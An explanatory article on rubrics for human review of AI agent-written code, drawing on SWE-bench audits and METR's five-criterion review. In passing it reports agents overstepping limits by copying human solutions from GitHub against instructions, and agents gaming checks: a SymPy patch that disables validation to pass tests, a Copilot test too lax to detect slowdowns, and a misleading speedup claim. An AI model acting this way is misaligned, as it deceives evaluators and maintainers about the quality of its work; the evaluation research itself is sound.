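# Designing rubrics for human review of agent-written code

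## Why people review code that has already passed its tests

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a code repository by itself, reading and editing the project's files and running commands until it has a change to submit. Programmers call this change a patch, whoever wrote it. A pull request (PR) is a patch submitted with a request to merge it into the project's main code, and the people who can accept or reject it are the project's maintainers.

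Most published scores for coding agents come from tests rather than maintainers' judgments. An evaluator gives the agent a few hundred tasks, runs tests on every patch and reports the share that pass. Some evaluators, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also have experienced programmers judge agents' patches against a written list of criteria. This takes far longer, but they do it to assess what the tests leave out.

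### From an issue to a grade

A small change to Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows the usual procedure. Django can open a command-line session on a PostgreSQL database. In one issue (an entry on a project's public list of bugs and requests), someone proposed that Django start this session with Python's standard `subprocess.run` function and pass the database password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another. An agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It finds the file that starts the session, changes a few lines and submits the patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one agent's attempt, with the central line `env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`.

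An automated grader then passes or fails the patch by running tests that the agent never saw. Here the test sets the password to `secret` and checks that `secret` arrives. It does, so the patch passes.

The tests come from the project's history. When a human developer fixed the issue, the pull request also contained new tests. Benchmark builders keep the human fix as a reference, called the golden patch, and use the tests for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and are used to catch damage to the rest of the program. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test of both kinds.

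The golden patch for the Django issue differs from the agent's in one function call. It stores `str(passwd)`, because an environment variable has to be text. If someone has entered the password in Django's settings as the number 12345, the golden patch converts it to text, while the agent's patch breaks. The original tests contained no numeric password, and Yu and colleagues counted 25 agent patches that passed despite this omission.

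A maintainer might not spot the missing conversion, but would still look at more than the test result. Google's public guide for reviewers, eng-practices' *What to look for in a code review*, puts overall design first, which covers whether the change belongs in this codebase and fits the rest of the system. Functionality comes next, and includes whether what the developer intended is good for the people who will use the code, including later developers.

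### Three questions about one patch

Tests check whether a patch works, but a working patch may still not be mergeable, meaning good enough that a maintainer would accept it without substantial further work. For example, it can duplicate a function the project already has or lack documentation. A reviewer who rejects a patch can also estimate how much work remains, usually as the time a person would need to make it mergeable (the time to fix).

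A patch that does not fully work can be closer to usable than one that passes every test. A maintainer could finish the Django patch by adding one function call and a test. Another patch might pass every test but need a rewrite because its code is in the wrong part of the project. A pass-or-fail score would rank the second patch above the first, even if the tests were perfect.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 calls the two ways of grading algorithmic scoring and holistic evaluation. In algorithmic scoring, a program, typically a set of tests, determines the result. Holistic evaluation means judging how usable the submission is as a whole, rather than judging a single property of it.

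Holistic review can follow a rubric instead of a reviewer's gut feeling. A rubric is a written list of criteria, with a rule for judging each and a rule for combining the judgements. A rubric for the Django patch might cover whether every legal password reaches the database, whether the patch includes a test and whether the code follows Django's conventions. Its author could make the password criterion a blocker, meaning that a patch that fails it is unacceptable regardless of the other criteria. Two reviewers who disagree about the patch can then at least identify the criterion they disagree about.

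### Tests that accept wrong code

The Django task belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Most research on grading errors concerns SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened. If the standard is whether the code is correct, a wrong patch that the grader accepts is a false positive.

Some false positives occur because SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the human developer changed in the original pull request. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on the passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*).

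Errors that no existing test covers are harder to find. To find them, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests on which the agent's patch and the golden patch behave differently. They obtained such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behavior is not necessarily an error, so they reviewed a sample of 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of the sample certainly incorrect.

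Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, though the point had none. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. The golden patch fixed the check instead. To be sure which patch was right, Wang and colleagues had to look up how two other functions in the library work.

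Yu and colleagues went further by having a model write tests for lines that the original tests never reached, then invent plausible but wrong patches and write tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top thirty agents on the leaderboard, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The rejection rate is less certain than it looks, because a majority vote of three language models decided which invented patches counted as wrong, and a new test can require more than the issue did. The numeric password case is arguable because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, mentions the function and the variable but not numeric passwords.

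### Tests that reject right code

By the same standard, a false negative is a correct patch that the grader fails. The usual cause is a test that checks a detail the issue doesn't specify. In another Django task, a form field for dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The issue says that the field should not crash, but the test also requires it to return exactly the text `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

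That example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). Aggarwal and Hu searched the whole benchmark for such tests using two LLM judges, language models that grade material against written criteria. Each judge read a task's issue and tests and assessed whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%.

Since the judges only read text, Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. They had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they did the same for tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% passed. The gap is fair evidence that many flagged tests are too strict. It does not show that 61% of the patches were correct, because a patch can be wrong in the part that the looser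 test no longer checks.

Loosening a test so that it stops rejecting correct fixes can make it accept wrong ones. One of the loosened tests, for the Python code checker Pylint, accepts any absolute file path that names Pylint. Correct fixes pass, but so would a patch that returned `/tmp/pylint`, a location that nothing in the issue supports. A better test may well exist, but someone has to think of it before seeing the patches. A reviewer can read the patch and judge the choice its author made.

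### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

With SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three software developers checked each of 1,699 tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. They filtered out 68.3% of the tasks, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026). AI companies then quoted scores on the resulting 500-task benchmark in one model release after another.

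OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if every task outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

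In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, a Pylint test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the task description. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues together, and the agent was given a description of only one of them even though the tests covered all three.

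OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. Contamination makes over-specific tests worse because an agent can pass them by remembering the answer, while an equally able agent that has never seen the project's later history fails. For example, the tests of one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly call for. While working on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

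OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that human experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task to reduce ambiguity. The best model in Scale's first results resolved 23.3% of the public tasks. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

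OpenAI published the result in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two reviews. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Besides overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, the reviewers found tests that covered too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither count includes faults that it missed.

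Scale AI and its partner Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or withdrew 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. The 480 should not be compared with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of those tasks the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as the scripts that run the tests. In 141 cases the main fault was a test that depended on something the instructions never stated. The best agent now resolves 99.4% of the tasks, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the strongest agents. It has also never measured whether a maintainer would want their patches.

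### The trouble with asking people

Maintainers often do not want to merge agent-written code that has passed its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, which their own projects had once merged. Some apparent faults in patches are therefore due to variation in how maintainers judge them.

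Human review is also slow, and little of the work can be reused. A test can be run on the next agent's patch with almost no effort, but a reviewer has to start again. Wang and colleagues point out that the work done on one patch does not settle the verdict on another that is similar but not identical. At ten minutes per patch, reviewing the 11,041 passing patches that Yu and colleagues regraded would take about 1,840 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Ten minutes may be too low an estimate, since Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours settling doubts about 200 benchmark tasks, or about two hours per task.

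OpenAI nevertheless ended its February post by pointing to GDPval, another of its benchmarks, in which trained reviewers grade the work holistically. OpenAI calls this resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Human judgement covers more than tests do, but it is slower and more expensive, and it can vary between reviewers. Rubric designers try to keep that breadth while limiting the time, expense and inconsistency.

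## A first rubric in use: METR's five yes-or-no criteria

In August 2025 METR reviewed a small batch of agent patches with a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria. METR's research update, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, so its success rates are out of date. The rubric is still a useful first example because METR published the criteria, the results and three completed scorecards.

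METR wanted to reconcile two of its own findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on automatically graded tasks that would take a person around an hour. But in the randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 issues in projects they knew well, and took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI. METR suspected that the discrepancy was partly due to work that tests don't measure.

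Becker and colleagues had already observed that agents working alone on some of the trial's projects often got the core functionality right but left out documentation, broke style rules or omitted important tests. METR's rubric has a criterion for each of these faults, so it seems to be based on problems already seen in agents' work.

### The issues and the agent

METR took 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large library of JavaScript functions, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs for tests. METR kept only issues for which the human developer had written unit tests, and started with the ones that had taken the least time. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. They reported these times themselves, including time spent on any changes after a colleague's review. The trial allowed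 AI on just over half of its issues, so some of the times may include work done with AI.

METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the issues in a basic setup without specialised tools and graded its patches in the usual way, with the human developers' hidden tests. On average, 38% of the runs passed, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR considers this close to the model's success rate of about 50% on one-hour tasks, which suggests that the core logic of these issues was not unusually hard. The comparison is loose because maintainers who knew the code supplied the times for these issues, while contractors with little background supplied many of the times for the other tasks.

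METR then picked one run per issue at random for manual review. It ran out of time for three of them, which left 15 patches. Four of the 15 (27%) had passed the tests. This figure is fairer to compare with the review results than the 38%, which includes runs that nobody reviewed.

### The criteria and the results

To decide whether a patch was mergeable, the reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

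- **Core functionality:** the central logic of the change is missing or wrong.
- **Testing coverage:** major parts of the change lack adequate tests.
- **Documentation:** important documentation is missing or falls short of the project's standards.
- **Linting, formatting and typing:** the code breaks the project's rules on style or data types. Linting means running a program that looks for such violations.
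- **Other code quality:** the code is verbose, brittle or hard to read or maintain, or has some other problem that would probably stop a maintainer from merging it.

Reviewers scored each patch 0 or 1 on each criterion. Failing any one criterion made a patch unmergeable, so all five were blockers. The reviewers also estimated how long each patch would take to fix.

None of the 15 patches was mergeable. METR reported the share of patches with each fault, separately for those that passed the tests and those that failed. The counts in brackets follow from its percentages.

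| Fault | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% (11) | 25% (1) |
| Testing coverage | 91% (10) | 100% (4) |
| Documentation | 89% (8 of 9) | 75% (3) |
| Linting, formatting and typing | 73% (8) | 75% (3) |
| Other code quality | 64% (7) | 50% (2) |

METR left two tasks out of the documentation row because they needed no documentation.

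The reviewers' judgments of core functionality matched the test results for 14 of the 15 patches. The other patch passed every test, but a reviewer judged its central logic faulty. The other four faults were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so the test results did little to predict them. This is weak evidence because only four patches passed, and a single patch changes the rate among them by 25 percentage points.

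Every patch had at least three faults, nine had at least four, and three had all five. That makes 57 in total, an average of 3.8 per patch.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four patches that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other eleven. METR points out that 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers needed on average across all 18 issues. If the four issues with passing patches took the maintainers less time than average, the remaining work was more than a third of that time.

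### A scorecard worked through

One of the four passing patches added a function to stdlib-js for cutting text into pieces. A single visible character, which programmers call a grapheme cluster, can be several units in a computer's memory. The emoji of a family of four, for instance, consists of four separate person emoji and the invisible characters that join them. JavaScript's built-in `slice` can cut through the middle of a cluster, so the maintainers wanted a function, `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, that counts in whole clusters.

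METR found no fault in the **core functionality**. The agent's function finds each break between clusters, then cuts the text at the breaks it needs. One of the human developer's tests calls it with the text `hello`, a start of -5 and an end of -2. The function finds four breaks, so there are five clusters. Negative numbers count from the end of the text, so the function adds five to each and gets 0 and 3. It returns everything up to the third break, which is `hel`, as the test requires. The 26 test cases covered ten kinds of input, including emoji with skin tones and text in Hindi and Chinese. Because the tests were so thorough, METR treated passing them as strong evidence that the function was correct. It also found that the function worked the same way as the human version.

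METR faulted the pull request on three criteria: testing coverage; documentation; and linting, formatting and typing. It does not list what was missing, but it does mention that the pull request needed a lot of code besides the core function. The human version of that function is about 40 lines long, whereas, according to METR's later comparison with SWE-bench Verified, the human patches in this study averaged over 500 changed lines.

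The agent's code is at fault on **other code quality**. The library already had a function for counting clusters, `numGraphemeClusters`, but the agent wrote its own loop instead. It also added three input type checks that METR calls redundant and the human version omits. The agent's branch for zero clusters can never run, because the line above it sets the count to the number of breaks plus one.

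The patch had one good mark and four faults, and was not mergeable. The reviewer estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix, the lowest estimate for any patch that passed the tests, even though the other three patches that passed had only three faults each. The number of faults was therefore a poor guide to the work remaining, and METR's separate time estimate added information that the five marks could not provide.

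### When the issue leaves the behaviour open

METR published two more scorecards, and in both cases it is harder to say what correct code would do.

| | `sliceGraphemeClusters` | Type aliases | `forEach` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | no fault | fault | no fault |
| Testing coverage | fault | fault | fault |
| Documentation | fault | fault | fault |
| Linting, formatting and typing | fault | no fault | fault |
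| Other code quality | fault | no fault | no fault |
| Estimated time to fix | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |

The type alias issue comes from Hypothesis. Hypothesis generates test inputs from recipes called strategies, and its function `from_type` finds the strategy for a given type. A user reported that the function crashed on a type alias, which is a new name for an existing type. The agent's patch looks up the type behind the alias and uses that type's strategy, so the user's example works.

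But users of Hypothesis can also register their own strategy for a type. Two of the human developer's tests register one for an alias and check that Hypothesis uses it. The agent's patch doesn't use the registered strategy and fails both tests, so METR recorded a core functionality fault.

Nobody had mentioned registered strategies in the issue. A maintainer had commented that the code could treat aliases much like `NewType`, a related Python feature, and had linked to the lines that handle it. An agent that studied those lines might have found the missing requirement. METR does not describe this issue as unclear, and its mark is defensible if contributors should infer such requirements from neighbouring code. A Hypothesis maintainer could judge that better than an outside reviewer.

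METR itself was unsure about the `forEach` task. The maintainers of stdlib-js wanted a function that calls a given piece of code once for each element of an array. The agent's version returns the array when it finishes, while the human version returns nothing. The agent's version also skips empty positions, unlike the human one. The issue does not settle either point, and none of the six tests checks them. The reviewer thought JavaScript's own `forEach` probably skips empty positions too, and did not count either difference as a fault.

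So when the issue didn't specify a point, reviewers faulted the agent only if a test covered it. Two cases are too few to show a general habit, but reviewers may have let the tests decide the core functionality mark. If so, the agreement on 14 of 15 patches is less impressive than it looks. An evaluator could check this by hiding the test results until the reviewer has marked the patch.

The estimated times also rank the two patches in the opposite order from the tests. The `forEach` patch passed its tests but needed an estimated 30 minutes of work. The type alias patch failed its tests but needed only 20 minutes, mainly because the core fix was so short.

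### The reviewers and their estimates

METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and METR used maintainers only for its 2026 study. The agent's instructions included a warning that the pull request's reviewer would not know the repository well. This unfamiliarity matters most for documentation and code quality, where the reviewer has to know what the project expects. An outsider can miss a rule that maintainers enforce, or enforce a written rule that maintainers usually let pass. The published marks do not show which error was more common.

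The reviewers also knew that an agent had written every patch, and they did not apply the rubric to any human patches. A reviewer looking for five kinds of fault may find some in good human work too. Without a golden baseline, nobody can tell how many of the maintainers' own patches would have passed the same review with no faults found.

METR reports no second rating of any patch, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement. The number of faults per patch partly makes up for this. Every patch had at least three, and a reviewer would have to be wrong about all of them for the patch to deserve a different verdict. If each recorded fault independently had a one in five chance of being a mistake, a patch with three faults would really be clean less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But independence is doubtful, because a reviewer who is too strict about documentation may well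 be too strict about tests.

The fix times are much less reliable. The reviewers estimated them by comparing the agent's patch with the finished human one, without input from the original developers. METR calls the estimates very rough and subjective. Seeing the human patch could make a repair look quicker than it would be for someone starting from the agent's patch alone, or slower if the reviewer counted harmless differences as work. METR also does not specify how well the person making the repair should know the project, which alone could change an estimate considerably. The figures support the claim that the passing patches needed more than trivial fixes, but not a precise comparison between 26 and 42 minutes.

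### Strict projects, thin instructions and copied answers

Both projects are large and old, with roughly 8 million lines of code in stdlib-js and 100,000 in Hypothesis, and hundreds of people have contributed to them. Projects of that size depend on documentation and consistent style more than a small private program does. METR accepts that agents might do better where standards are looser. But even if a team dropped the criteria for documentation and tests, all 15 patches would still have at least one fault.

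The choice of issues may have had the opposite effect. METR needed issues with good unit tests, and work that is easy to test may also be easier to describe clearly. If so, the average issue in these projects would be harder for an agent than the ones in the study.

The instructions may have caused some of the faults. METR told the agent to test its solution and run any linting steps it found in the repository, but did not mention documentation. It asked for the scripts used in testing and for detailed instructions that a reviewer could follow, but not for unit tests in the project's own format. METR spent only a few hours refining these instructions, and thinks that a prompt written for the particular project might close some of the gap. The agent also received no feedback before submitting its work. A maintainer could have told it that the documentation was missing and let it try again.

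Linting is a different matter, because METR did ask for it. Eleven of the 15 patches still had a linting, formatting or typing fault.

METR also excluded several runs in which the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR had given the agent internet access and encouraged it to look up discussions and earlier pull requests, but did not allow it to look at later code. METR then checked every other run on the same issues and excluded a few more. It caught the copying by reading the agents' work; an automated grader would have accepted a correct copy. The exclusions may leave the issues whose solutions were easiest to find underrepresented, but METR does not say how many runs it excluded or from which issues. Blocking access to the project's later history would have avoided the problem.

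### How much zero out of fifteen can show

The first version of METR's main chart showed 0% of patches as mergeable, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0. Taken literally, that interval meant the agent could never produce a mergeable patch on issues like these. METR replaced the chart on 13 August 2025 and acknowledged the interval was wrong.

METR does not explain how the mistake came about, but the usual formula produces this result. It estimates the standard error of a success rate p from n attempts as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With no successes, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the same problem on a mathematics benchmark that also has 15 questions. The bootstrap, a common alternative that draws new samples at random from the observed results, fails too, because a sample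 drawn from 15 failures can only contain failures.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by working directly with the probability of the result. Suppose the agent's true rate of mergeable patches is p. The probability that 15 patches in a row are unmergeable is (1 − p)^15. At a true rate of 10% that is about 0.21, so a result of 0 out of 15 would not be surprising. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing no successes falls to 0.025:

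(1 − p)^n = 0.025, and so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The upper limit is 22% for 15 patches and 60% for the four patches that passed the tests. Even if half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches one time in sixteen. Four patches are therefore too few to estimate reliably how often a patch that passes its tests is also mergeable.

These limits are slightly conservative. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower and here gives limits of 20% and 49%. Both methods assume that the reviewers made no mistakes and that the patches are independent draws from the same kind of work. At least 12 of the 15 patches came from stdlib-js, so the limits apply mostly to that project.

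A larger sample would have narrowed the range only slowly. To bring the Clopper–Pearson limit below 5%, METR would have had to review 72 patches without finding a mergeable one.

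## Choosing and wording the criteria

Anyone writing a new rubric can draw on METR's five criteria, studies of thousands of agent pull requests, and the guides that software organisations write for their own reviewers.

### Why maintainers merge or reject agents' pull requests

Three studies from 2026 use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed pull requests from popular projects. They removed those without human comments and sampled 717 of the remaining 9,799. Two people independently read the discussion, test results and later changes for each one and worked out how the project had reached its decision. They sorted the 353 rejections into three groups:

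| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear agent failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections substantially overstate agents' errors. The size of the overstatement depends on how silent closures are counted. If they are excluded, agent failures account for 126 of 236 rejections, or 53%. If they were all agent failures, the share would be 69%. It is also unclear why so many silent closures remained after the filter for human comments.

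Their other conclusion, that merge outcomes alone do not reflect an agent's capability, is better supported. In 56 of the 364 merged pull requests (15.4%), a reviewer either gave feedback that the agent acted on or changed the code personally. These interventions commonly concerned missing tests, project conventions or the setup of automatic checks, rather than core functionality. Agent failures accounted for 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24% for Cognition's Devin, whose pull requests were more often closed for workflow reasons. A ranking of agents by merge rate would therefore partly reflect differences between the projects they worked in.

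*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, 71.5% of which had been merged. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature relates to the odds of merging while holding the others constant. Receiving at least one review had the strongest correlation with merging. Larger changes had lower odds, as did pull requests whose commit history was rewritten during review. Adding tests made no significant difference.

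The correlation does not show that reviews cause merges. Nachuma and Zibran suggest that reviewers spend time on changes that already look viable. They also read 30 merged and 30 unmerged pull requests. In every merged one, a reviewer had given concrete feedback and the agent had acted on it. That can't be typical, because 79% of the merged pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' sample show no such exchange. The unmerged ones are more useful for designing a rubric. Ten failed over a design disagreement and seven because the solution was incomplete. Only two failed mainly because the code was incorrect or did not pass the automatic checks.

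Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent patches meant to make software faster. A project's record of merging agent pull requests explained whether it accepted a patch better than the other properties they measured. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these patches, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. For example, one project's owner merged a patch by GitHub's Copilot agent after 18 minutes without a comment. In another project, a Copilot patch for an unrelated problem, with a description of almost the same length and layout, was closed unmerged after seven days, also without a comment. The first project had merged seven of its eight other closed agent pull requests, and the second had merged two of 14. The patches also differed, so the pair only illustrates the pattern.

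An evaluator should therefore not choose criteria by how well they predict merging. Whether anyone reviewed the pull request strongly predicts merging, but it isn't a property of the patch, and a rubric built this way would leave out tests. The studies are more useful as a record of faults: code that doesn't work, incomplete solutions, missing tests, ignored conventions, oversized changes and designs that don't fit the project.

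### Seven candidate criteria

A reviewer can check a criterion by running a command, comparing two things or using judgement. Running a command leaves the least room for disagreement, but most criteria need a mix of these methods.

| Criterion | A patch fails if | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | it gives a wrong result in a case that the issue states or clearly implies | a command for each case, and judgement about which cases count |
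| No damage to other code | something outside the task worked before and no longer works | a comparison of the old and new code |
| Tests | its tests would not notice if the new behaviour broke | a command |
| Documentation | the documentation is now wrong, or leaves out something users need to know | a comparison with the project's documentation |
| Formatting and typing | the project's own checks report a new violation | a command |
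| Scope | it contains a change that the task does not need | judgement |
| Readability and maintainability | another developer would struggle to understand or change it | judgement |

For **correct behaviour**, the reviewer lists the cases that the issue covers and runs the patch on each. In the Django task, someone has to decide whether a numeric password is one of those cases. eng-practices warns that running the code often won't reveal faults in parallel programs, such as two parts waiting for each other forever, so the reviewer must think these through. A difference from the golden patch is not a fault in itself. The code-review chapter of Google's book on software engineering tells reviewers to accept the author's approach unless an alternative is easier to understand or works better.

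A patch can also do what its author intended and still bring no benefit. Qi and colleagues describe a Copilot patch that moved some slow loading from a program's start to its first `INIT` command. According to Copilot's description, loading the module now took 13 milliseconds instead of about 170. The maintainer replied that there is always an `INIT` command, so every session would still do the slow work. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the patch achieves the task's purpose.

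To check for **damage to other code**, the reviewer runs the project's full test suite before and after the patch and looks for tests that fail only after it. This criterion covers behaviour that the patch should have left alone. The changes the task asked for are judged under the "correct behaviour" criterion.

Test suites can miss this kind of damage. Qi and colleagues generated extra tests for 30 merged patches and compared the outputs of the old and new code. The outputs differed for 24 patches. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless, but the other 14 changed the software's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. One patch altered a permission check so that a failed condition on one role could hide a permission the role should have inherited. This comparison works best for patches meant only to make code faster, because their outputs should not change. For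 other patches, the reviewer has to separate intended differences from unintended ones.

The presence of **tests** is weak evidence of their quality. eng-practices tells reviewers to consider whether the tests will "actually fail when the code is broken." One way to find out is to run the patch's tests on the old code. Qi and colleagues did this for 28 merged patches, and for 17 of them all the tests passed. One Copilot patch added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

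The figure of 17 out of 28 does not apply to bug fixes. A patch that only makes code faster leaves the results unchanged, so ordinary tests of those results should pass both before and after the patch. But if a test for a bug fix passes on the broken code, it does not check the fix.

New features need a different check, because any test of a function that does not exist yet will fail on the old code. The reviewer can break the new function on purpose and see whether a test fails. In `sliceGraphemeClusters`, for example, the reviewer could delete the lines that handle negative numbers.

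Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is a poor substitute for these checks. *Critiquing tests* (ploeh blog, 2026) calls coverage useless as a target because it is easy to game, but suggests reconsidering it now that language models write many tests. In the merged patches that Qi and colleagues studied, the tests ran a median of 89% of the changed lines that mattered for speed, but most of the patches had tests that also passed on the old code.

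For **documentation**, the reviewer starts with what users will notice. eng-practices calls for an update when a change affects how people build, test, use or release the code. If the patch removes code, the reviewer should also consider whether to remove its documentation. Recently merged pull requests show how much documentation the project normally expects, such as a separate page for each new function. A bug fix that makes the code match its existing documentation needs no update, so the criterion does not apply.

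**Formatting and typing** should not depend on anyone's opinion, so the reviewer runs the project's own formatter, linter and type checker on the old and new code and counts only the new violations. Under eng-practices, reviewers may mention a preference that the style guide does not cover, but may not block a change because of it. These commands are worth running even when the tests pass. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which many patches passed their unit tests but failed a project's wider checks because of style or hidden damage.

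For **scope**, Google's *Small CLs* (changelists, Google's term for patches) recommends one self-contained change per patch. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too many, but the spread also matters: a 200-line change may be fine in one file but too large across 50. A fixed line limit would be too crude for a rubric, since even a 500-line limit could fail many of the human-written patches in METR's 2025 study.

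A reviewer can judge part of a patch to be out of scope if the task would still be complete without it. Google allows small clean-ups, such as renaming a variable, but prefers a separate patch for larger reorganisation. According to the guide for Chromium, the open-source browser project, reviewers can check moved code faster when nothing else has changed.

Counting files can also be misleading. In one of Qi and colleagues' cases, Devin edited one source file and also submitted three files that a build tool had generated from it. That makes four changed files, but only one contains the fix. Whether submitting the generated files is a fault depends on whether the project keeps such files in its repository.

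**Readability and maintainability** depend most on judgement. eng-practices considers code too complex if readers can't understand it quickly or are likely to introduce bugs when they use or change it. It also warns against over-engineering, such as making code more general than the project currently needs. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* also lists duplicate code, poor names and overly large files as problems. The reviewer has to look beyond the changed lines, since four new lines can seem harmless on their own but be part of a 50-line method that needs splitting up.

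### Wording a criterion so that two people read it alike

METR's criterion for tests is hard to apply consistently. A patch has a fault if "major components of the task do not have adequate tests written". One reviewer might consider a single test of the main function adequate, while another might expect a test for every kind of input. A sharper version, for patches that change existing behaviour, could look like this:

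> **Tests of the change.** At least one automated test in the patch fails on the old code and passes on the new code.
>
> **Pass:** A test sets the Django database password to `secret` and checks that `secret` arrives in the environment variable.
>
> **Fail:** The only new test checks that the function for starting a database session exists. It passes on the old code too.
>
> **Not applicable:** The task does not change what the code does, for example because it only renames things.

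This criterion covers only whether the tests can detect the change. If it also required the tests to be readable, reviewers would not know how to mark an effective test that is hard to read. An evaluator who cares about both needs a separate criterion for readability.

The examples of a pass and a fail, often called anchors, should be close to the boundary between the two. An example with no tests at all would help reviewers only with cases that were already obvious. The `secret` test is a useful anchor because it meets the criterion even though it would miss the fault with numeric passwords, which shows reviewers that the criterion does not require thorough tests.

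METR's scorecards could supply further anchors. The return value in the `forEach` task would be a good example of a pass for correct behaviour, because it shows reviewers what to do when the issue leaves a point open.

Two criteria can also count the same fault twice. To avoid this, the reviewer can check whether one repair would fix the problem under both criteria. If a linter flags an unused variable, deleting the variable also makes the code easier to read, so the reviewer should record the fault only once, under formatting. If a patch omits a case from both the code and the tests, adding the missing code would still leave the test missing, so it is fair to record two faults.

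The "not applicable" option affects the results. If METR had counted the two patches that needed no documentation as passes, the rate of documentation faults among patches that failed their tests would have been 73% instead of 89%. The evaluator should decide which criteria apply to each task before anyone sees the patches. Otherwise a reviewer might excuse missing documentation because the rest of the patch looks good.

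A reviewer who lacks the information to decide needs a separate option, such as "cannot tell". Peralta and colleagues put a third of the rejections in an "unknown" category instead of guessing at the maintainers' reasons.

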